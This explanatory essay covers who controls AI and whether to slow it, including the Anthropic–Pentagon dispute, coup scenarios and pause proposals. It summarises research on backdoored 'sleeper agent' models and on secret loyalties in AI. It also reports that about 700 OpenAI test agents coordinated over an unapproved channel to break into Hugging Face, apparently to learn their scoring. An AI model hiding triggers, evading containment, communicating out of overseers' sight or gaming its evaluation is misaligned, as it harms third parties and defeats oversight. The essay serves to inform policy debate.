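Private companies fund most AI development. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate the four companies spend as much in about a week as fusion companies have ever raised. AI developers without such profits raise money from investors. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has ever raised in a listing. A government can influence fusion designs by attaching conditions to its grants, but grants give it little influence over companies with this much money.

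A few people own or direct the leading developers. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together have a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit the influence of investors. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic created a trust that can elect most of its directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

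Such arrangements can be weaker than they look. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal power to choose who ran the company, but the company could barely have operated if the staff had left.

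Governments hold the power to permit AI, and the European Union has gone furthest in writing that power into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties generally start at 10²⁵ training operations. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of data would take somewhat fewer. The law exempts AI that is only for military or national security purposes. It lets the EU keep a model off the European market, but not stop an American or Chinese company from building it.

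The United States does not require a licence to train or release a frontier model, and relies more on controlling chip exports. Exporters have needed licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The policy depends heavily on who is president and his priorities at the time. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia nevertheless left Chinese data-centre sales out of the forecast it published in August 2026.

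On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A company that broke it might still fear the president's anger, especially if it needed federal contracts or export licences. That fear is a deterrent, but it depends on one person's discretion, and a company cannot know in advance what will provoke him.

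Developers decide who gets access to a closed model, and some limit its most dangerous cyber features to selected customers. They lose this control once they publish the model's weights. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi released an open-weight model, which anyone with enough chips can now run. Xiaomi says the model scored 46.3 on an index of general ability compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

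Whoever gives the model its instructions has the power to use it. Developers try to limit this power through their terms of service, and in 2026 one developer had a dispute with the American military over what those terms should be.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute was between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

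American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

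In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new military platform for Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that he did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that he thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

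Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

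Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He made the designation official on 3 March. The next day, when Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here."

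The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials, rather than an unelected executive like Amodei, should decide what the military does within the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful uses. A commander under missile attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to approve an exception to one of its limits, but Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time if it wanted one.

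The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the limits would have constrained the military little in the short run, and the two sides were arguing mostly over who had the right to set them.

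Anthropic objected to a penalty that went far beyond losing the contract; it did not claim that the Pentagon had to buy its products. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the measures, and it feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood in full. On 9 March, Anthropic (2026) petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and sued in California. It needed two cases because Hegseth had used two different laws.

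### What the courts decided

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude or switch it off in the middle of an operation. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are obscure. It still argued that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

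The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks, and that its reasons did not matter.

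This reading is so broad that, as National Law Review points out, a software company could qualify as a supply chain risk simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen Henderson dissented for a similar reason, warning that the government could blacklist any contractor who openly enforced lawful terms that officials disliked.

The majority had some grounds for caution. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues,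 most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A dishonest supplier could therefore hide harmful behaviour in a model, and its customer would struggle to find it. The same risk applies to every supplier, including the ones the Pentagon has turned to instead.

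The difference between the laws explains why one designation fell and the other survived, but the two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. majority concluded that they were responding to the failed negotiation, since the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and attacked its ideology when he announced the decision, which supports Lin's conclusion. The timing fits either explanation, because Amodei's public refusal the day before was both a statement to the press and a rejection of the contract.

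On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

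Neither side has softened much. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, much more than the two limits in the California record. Yet parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic on its cybersecurity model, Mythos, and the company signed the White House accord four days after losing in Washington.

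Anthropic owned Claude throughout but had very little power over the copies the military already had. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic could refuse to supply new models on the Pentagon's terms, and the government could make refusing expensive. Congress had more authority than either to decide whether AI may select and kill people or sift data on the whole population. If Congress had passed clear laws on both, much less would have depended on a supplier's terms of service.

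### Four answers to who should control AI

Some people would leave AI with private firms and rely on law to restrain them. The best argument for this is that it divides power among several organizations. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and challenge it in court, whereas the head of a state laboratory who refused would probably have been replaced quickly. But one firm's refusal achieves little if others will do the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Firms also face pressure to release products quickly, and the law can restrain them only if legislators have written it and regulators have the staff to enforce it.

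National governments have a stronger claim to legitimacy. They already control armies and nuclear weapons, they can keep secrets better than most companies, and voters can remove at least some of them. A government that owned all the AI developers in its territory could also stop them from racing one another. The main objection is that the same officials would then command the police, the army and the most capable AI, and no independent company could refuse them. Government ownership also would not stop a rival state from building the same technology, just as it did not with the hydrogen bomb.

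Private owners can also gain influence inside a government. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that Musk, who runs an AI developer, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, help lead a Pentagon panel on future military technology. Three watchdog groups have sued over its secrecy. On 23 November, a federal judge ordered everyone involved to preserve their records but has not ruled on whether the panel broke the law. Moving control from companies to the state may change less than it seems if the companies' owners advise the state on what to buy.

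An international body could end the race between countries as well as the race between firms. In 1946, a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a similar body for nuclear energy, which would own uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it would have had to accept inspections and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Today, the leader in AI would likewise have to hand over its most valuable technology, and its rivals would have to accept limits while the leader still had it. If the body came to hold the world's only frontier AI, nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct it. A body that inspects without owning anything, as the IAEA does, is less dangerous and easier to join, but it can only report violations.

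The last answer is to distribute AI as widely as possible, mainly by publishing model weights. No company or government could then cut people off, independent researchers could look for hidden flaws, and potential tyrants would face opponents with similar tools. But the few people who want to cause mass harm would also have access. If they made up one in ten million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, there would be 70 of them. A company can watch for such users and close their accounts, but nobody can do that once the weights are published.

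Publishing a model's weights also distributes power less evenly than it appears to. Someone with a single chip and someone with 100,000 can download the same model, but the second person can do roughly 100,000 times as much work with it. Wide distribution therefore protects people from losing access to AI, but protects them much less from someone who has far more compute.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

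People who want to seize a country usually need many others to help, and those others can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI could remove this protection if it became good enough to replace soldiers, officials and analysts.

Suppose a leader needs 100 officers to cooperate, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is

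0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If AI systems replace 90 of the officers and always obey, the leader needs only the other ten, and the chance rises to

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Real officers watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so the first figure is probably too low. Still, the leader's chances are much better than before, even though each remaining officer is as loyal as before.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this worry by describing three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state or chief executive could openly deploy systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then install throughout the government and army. Hubinger and colleagues have created this kind of hidden behaviour on a small scale. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than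 anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

They mostly propose dividing power over AI. They want developers to make models refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities. They also want military AI to follow the law, and no small group to direct too much of it.

This research consists largely of scenarios, and nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup. The scenarios also require more capable and reliable systems than armies have today, particularly in robotics. But the reasoning is sound enough that it matters a great deal who owns the AI. It also raises a problem for both sides of the Pentagon dispute. A military model that does whatever its commanders order removes the chance that a soldier will refuse an illegal command, while one that refuses whatever its developer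 dislikes gives the developer some power over the army. It would be safer for legislators to set the grounds for refusal in public, and for auditors independent of the Pentagon and the developer to check that the model follows them.

### When a better owner is not enough

In cases of misuse and concentrated power, harm depends largely on who holds a technology and what they do with it. This is much less true when an AI system does something that none of the people in charge of it want. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of agents that it believed it had isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

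After an investigation, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. They were not serving a criminal or a foreign government, and OpenAI gained nothing from the attack.

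OpenAI funded the agents, owned their weights, had custody of the chips and set the task. By any ordinary standard it was in control, yet it did not know what the agents were doing. It is not clear that a different owner, with the same agents and the same test, would have helped. Anthropic, founded to make AI safer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Governments can also misjudge their technology, as the United States did with the Bravo hydrogen bomb test.

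OpenAI contained the agents in the Hugging Face incident once it knew about them, so the loss of control was not complete. The incident may have been partly a failure of ordinary security, since a more careful company might have isolated its agents better or noticed their messages sooner. The owner's care therefore makes some difference, and the main disagreement is over how much.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reckless owner's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe through deliberate misuse and, independently, a 10% chance of causing one through loss of control. The table compares this owner with three better ones.

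| Owner | Misuse | Loss of control | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Careful, but care barely improves control | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Never misuses AI, but has the same technical skill | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Careful, and care greatly improves control | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Replacing the reckless owner with any of the others is clearly worthwhile. But if care barely improves control, about four-fifths of the remaining danger comes from the technology itself, and even an owner with perfect intentions cannot reduce it much. If care greatly improves control, choosing the right owner solves most of both problems. Nobody knows which case better describes the most capable systems, because that depends on whether safety methods that work on today's models will work on later ones.

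Who holds the model also affects what happens after a failure. OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled. If someone else had run similar agents from published weights, OpenAI could not have switched them off, and Hugging Face would first have had to find out who was running them.

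## What slowing AI would gain and cost

Even a careful owner can't prevent loss of control until researchers have worked out how. Slowing AI could give them time to do so, even if nobody can stop AI from arriving. Legislators, who work slowly, would also have time to catch up. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Waiting can also reveal problems that testing misses, because some side effects appear only after people have lived with a technology for years.

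### What a year of waiting has to achieve

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI system that has a 95% chance of being safe and worth V, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 20V if released. If the system is safe, releasing it a year later reduces its value by 3%. If tests during that year show that it is dangerous, the developer scraps it and avoids the loss.

Let *r* be the chance that the tests reveal a danger that really exists. On average, waiting saves

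0.05 × r × 20V = r × V

and costs

0.95 × 0.03V = 0.0285V.

Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if *r* is above about 3%, meaning the tests need to catch only about 3 in 100 real dangers. The threshold is this low because the possible loss is so much larger than the loss from waiting.

If there is a 90% chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous system during the year, waiting prevents the loss only one time in ten, so *r* has to be above about 29%.

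The higher figure applies to the developer, which loses a year's income whatever the rival does. The public still gets the benefits on time if the rival releases a safe system, so its expected loss from waiting also falls by 90% and its threshold stays at about 3%. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile for the public even when it isn't for the company, which is a reason to set rules instead of relying on companies to wait voluntarily.

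Each row of the table changes one number in the example.

| Change | Required r with no rival | Required r if a rival is 90% likely to release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 29% |
| The loss is 100V | 0.6% | 6% |
| A year's wait costs 10% of V | 10% | 95% |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 15% | Waiting never pays |

The example compares releasing the system now with releasing it later, but leaves out the option of abandoning it. With no rival, releasing it now loses 0.05V on average, so abandoning it would be slightly better. Waiting is better than abandoning it only if *r* is above about 8%. People who think a technology is bound to arrive rule out abandoning it from the start.

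### How long a delay is worth its price

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If powerful AI could lead to such discoveries sooner, more people would die with every year of delay.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, compares these costs with the danger. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, people alive today gain from another year of delay only when it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith reports that Nick Bostrom used this kind of reasoning in 2026 to argue that delays of more than a few years are generally not in the interest of people now living. This can be true even if the initial risk is 99%, because the benefit of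 delay depends on how fast the risk falls.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist, and Carlsmith considers ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith weighs the benefit of delay against the risk of some other existential catastrophe in the meantime, such as an engineered pandemic, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. On that basis, waiting would be justified even if the AI risk fell much more slowly than Bostrom's calculation requires.

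For example, suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a quarter of what remains. The first year reduces the risk by 5 percentage points and the second by 3.75. Someone using the 0.75-point standard would stop waiting after seven years, and someone using the 0.1-point standard after fourteen. But if each year of research removed only a fiftieth of the remaining risk, the first year would reduce it by 0.4 points. The first person would not wait at all, while the second would wait for decades.

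Nobody has measured how fast research reduces this risk. In Carlsmith's judgement, the early years of a delay would easily pass the test, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He also criticises people who favour a pause even if the risk is 1% or less without asking how quickly the risk would fall. The world could also become more dangerous during a delay, for example if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

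### A speed limit on technology

Waiting is not the only way to learn about a technology. People also learn by using it, although they may then discover a danger too late to undo it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, examine how a regulator should balance the two. In their model, a single firm develops a technology that is either good or harmful, and the regulator sets the rules. They make four main assumptions:

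- The technology can grow or stay at its current scale, but it can never shrink.
- The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does.
- The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.
- The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", which caps the scale of the technology in each period. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without penalty, but faces a prohibitive penalty for exceeding it. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the firm using only its own information, and revises the cap as it learns more.

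Their main result is that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it will take. Suppose, for example, that a good technology earns society 1 a year and a harmful one costs it 3, while the firm earns 1 from the good one and loses 1 from the harmful one. Ignoring the value of waiting for news, society should go ahead if the chance of harm is below 25%, but the firm will want to go ahead if it is below 50%. If the firm stops short of the cap, it must think harm is more likely than not, so society should want it to stop too. The regulator therefore needs to restrain the firm only when the firm wants to go too fast.

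Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace later. Under other rules, a firm might speed up or hold back to influence what the regulator does next. Both results still hold if society can make a harmful technology safe over time, through safety research or new laws, but finds this harder once the technology has grown.

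The model supports regulating with a cap but does not determine how high the cap should be. It leaves out rival firms and foreign governments. It also assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society and can measure the scale of the technology. Measuring scale is difficult for AI because training compute, the number of users and the share of research that AI does would each give a different measurement. The rule with the best worst-case outcome may also slow progress more than necessary most of the time.

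Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models, with regulators able to extend the wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Amodei compares the idea to the control rods that regulate a fission reactor's chain reaction.

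A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If a company takes 180 days to produce each new model, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 8% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 50% longer. If AI shortens the cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait makes it 47% longer and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. These figures assume that nothing useful happens during the wait. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its previous model.

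### Pauses, agreements and a treaty

The simplest way to slow AI is for one company to pause. The company needs nobody else's agreement, but its competitors will catch up if the pause outlasts its lead. Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a company has paused just by watching its data centres.

Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators access to its models. Since mid-October, six researchers from METR have had access to its new Claude models similar to what employees have, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* reports that such evaluators could review training and publish their findings without the company editing them, except to protect some confidential or sensitive information. This is much better than relying on a company's own claims, but the evaluators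 are there by invitation, and they cannot tell Anthropic what a rival without evaluators is doing.

In a coordinated slowdown, the leading companies would accept common limits. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support". The companies would also need a common measure of progress. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds, and a company could pass each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. It suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to locate the thresholds.

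Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. To compare companies fairly, evaluators would have to test every model on the same text, make sure that no model had been trained on it, and confirm that each company had submitted its best model. Even then, perplexity would be only a rough guide to what a model could do with hacking tools. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

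Researchers at MIRI, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that goes much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. It would work as follows:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
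- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
- Governments would forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- People could keep using existing AI models.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strictest rules, and several models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

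The limit on chips is meant to make secret training slow. A group of 16 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But 100 such groups in different places could reach 10²⁴ in 18 days if they worked together without losing speed.

Governments could start by counting new advanced chips as they leave the factory, since a handful of factories make nearly all of them. To find the chips already sold, they would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and inspections at short notice. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the monitored data centres until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

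Research would be much harder to police, because a better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which might expose a large programme but could easily miss a small one. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also admit that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that it could leak secrets and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence would be worse.

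### How governments could lose the option

States that could jointly stop AI today may be unable to later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways this could happen. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its treaty, sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| What goes wrong | Examples | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Smuggling, many new chip factories, tampering with monitors | With difficulty, in most cases |
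| Limits on training stop working | More efficient methods, training spread across small sites | With difficulty or hardly at all |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | The weights leak, or the model copies itself to other computers | Hardly at all |
| Politics turns against restraint | Dependence on AI, lobbying, refusal of inspections, war | Yes in some cases, with difficulty in others |

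The second group is a particular problem for the treaty. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years at the low end, or just over a year at the high end. A model that the treaty prohibits today could then fall below even the threshold for monitoring, unless governments kept lowering the limits or managed to hold back research.

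Training a model is also much easier to restrain than using one, which takes only a few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy, because training creates many copies.

Peter Barnett admits that nobody would recognise the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. He recommends that they track chips, fund ways to monitor them, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and start talking to China. The case for tracking chips is strong, because it costs relatively little and would also help a government that only wanted to enforce export controls. His advice to limit small buyers' chip purchases and have them rent computing power instead has a bigger drawback, because it would make everyone more dependent on a few large cloud companies. His uncertainty also means that governments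 may have many years left before the point of no return, or may already have passed it.

### Whether a slowdown could last

Carlsmith thinks that states could probably restrain AI for at least a few years, but is much more doubtful about decades. Like Grace, he thinks a country's best choice may be to do whatever its rival does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if a rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly. Racing is better if the rival is racing. But suppose the rival holds back, and that going slowly together leads to a world halfway between the one you want and the one the rival wants. Holding back is then better too, provided you value the rival's world at more than about a ninth of yours. Carlsmith recognises that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

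He is more hopeful about rules within one country. A national regulator can examine a company's safety evidence without passing its secrets to competitors, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building any. No such neutral body exists for the United States and China. To decide whether a new American model was safe, an international agency would need to see how it worked, and American officials would expect the agency's Chinese staff to report what they saw. A halt with no provision for approving new models would avoid this problem but leave no agreed way to end the halt.

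Secret research limits how long a slowdown could last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a hidden project with 10% of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A pause might slow these efficiency gains by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed them up. To be confident that no such project existed anywhere, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls extremely scary.

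He worries most that a slowdown could concentrate power, especially if one country used overwhelming military strength to enforce it or if everyone merged their AI work into a single project. He still wants governments to build the means to slow AI, and thinks even a temporary slowdown would be valuable, because the first few years of extra safety research would probably achieve the most.

### The dispute of 2026

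In 2026, the leading AI companies began slowing some of their own work and asking for limits on everyone's work. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

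In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing. Days later, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other developers, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile.

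This agreement committed the companies to little. As Diario TI pointed out, Amodei's essay set no timetable, no limit on compute and no common measure of how much each company should slow down. Anthropic's only immediate step was to accept outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Trump refused, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a call that the United States had to beat China and that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also ruled out a moratorium because he thought it would make the country lose its lead over China.

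The Chinese government also objected. Asked about the calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance. That charge has some basis, since Amodei's plan combines a slower pace with tighter controls on chips for China. But the government did not dismiss the danger. Mint reports that China's internet regulator issued an updated safety framework, which calls for monitoring whether AI is moving beyond human control.

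In late September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this to make AI legislation more likely, though Trump could veto a bill.

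On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. OpenAI published its plan for capability thresholds the same day. The plan drew on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

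Both companies were still competing. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google had released four since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay.

At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese advisers rejected the companies' call to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But he also called AI an engineering system that people build rather than an uncontrollable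 force of nature, and wanted a law requiring companies to report incidents, as airlines do.

The two sides agree more on what to restrict than on how fast AI should advance overall. Gao wants limits only on systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei has a similar concern about AI that builds its successors. Such limits work only if developers can recognise these systems in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, companies have a reason to slow down before their models reach those limits.

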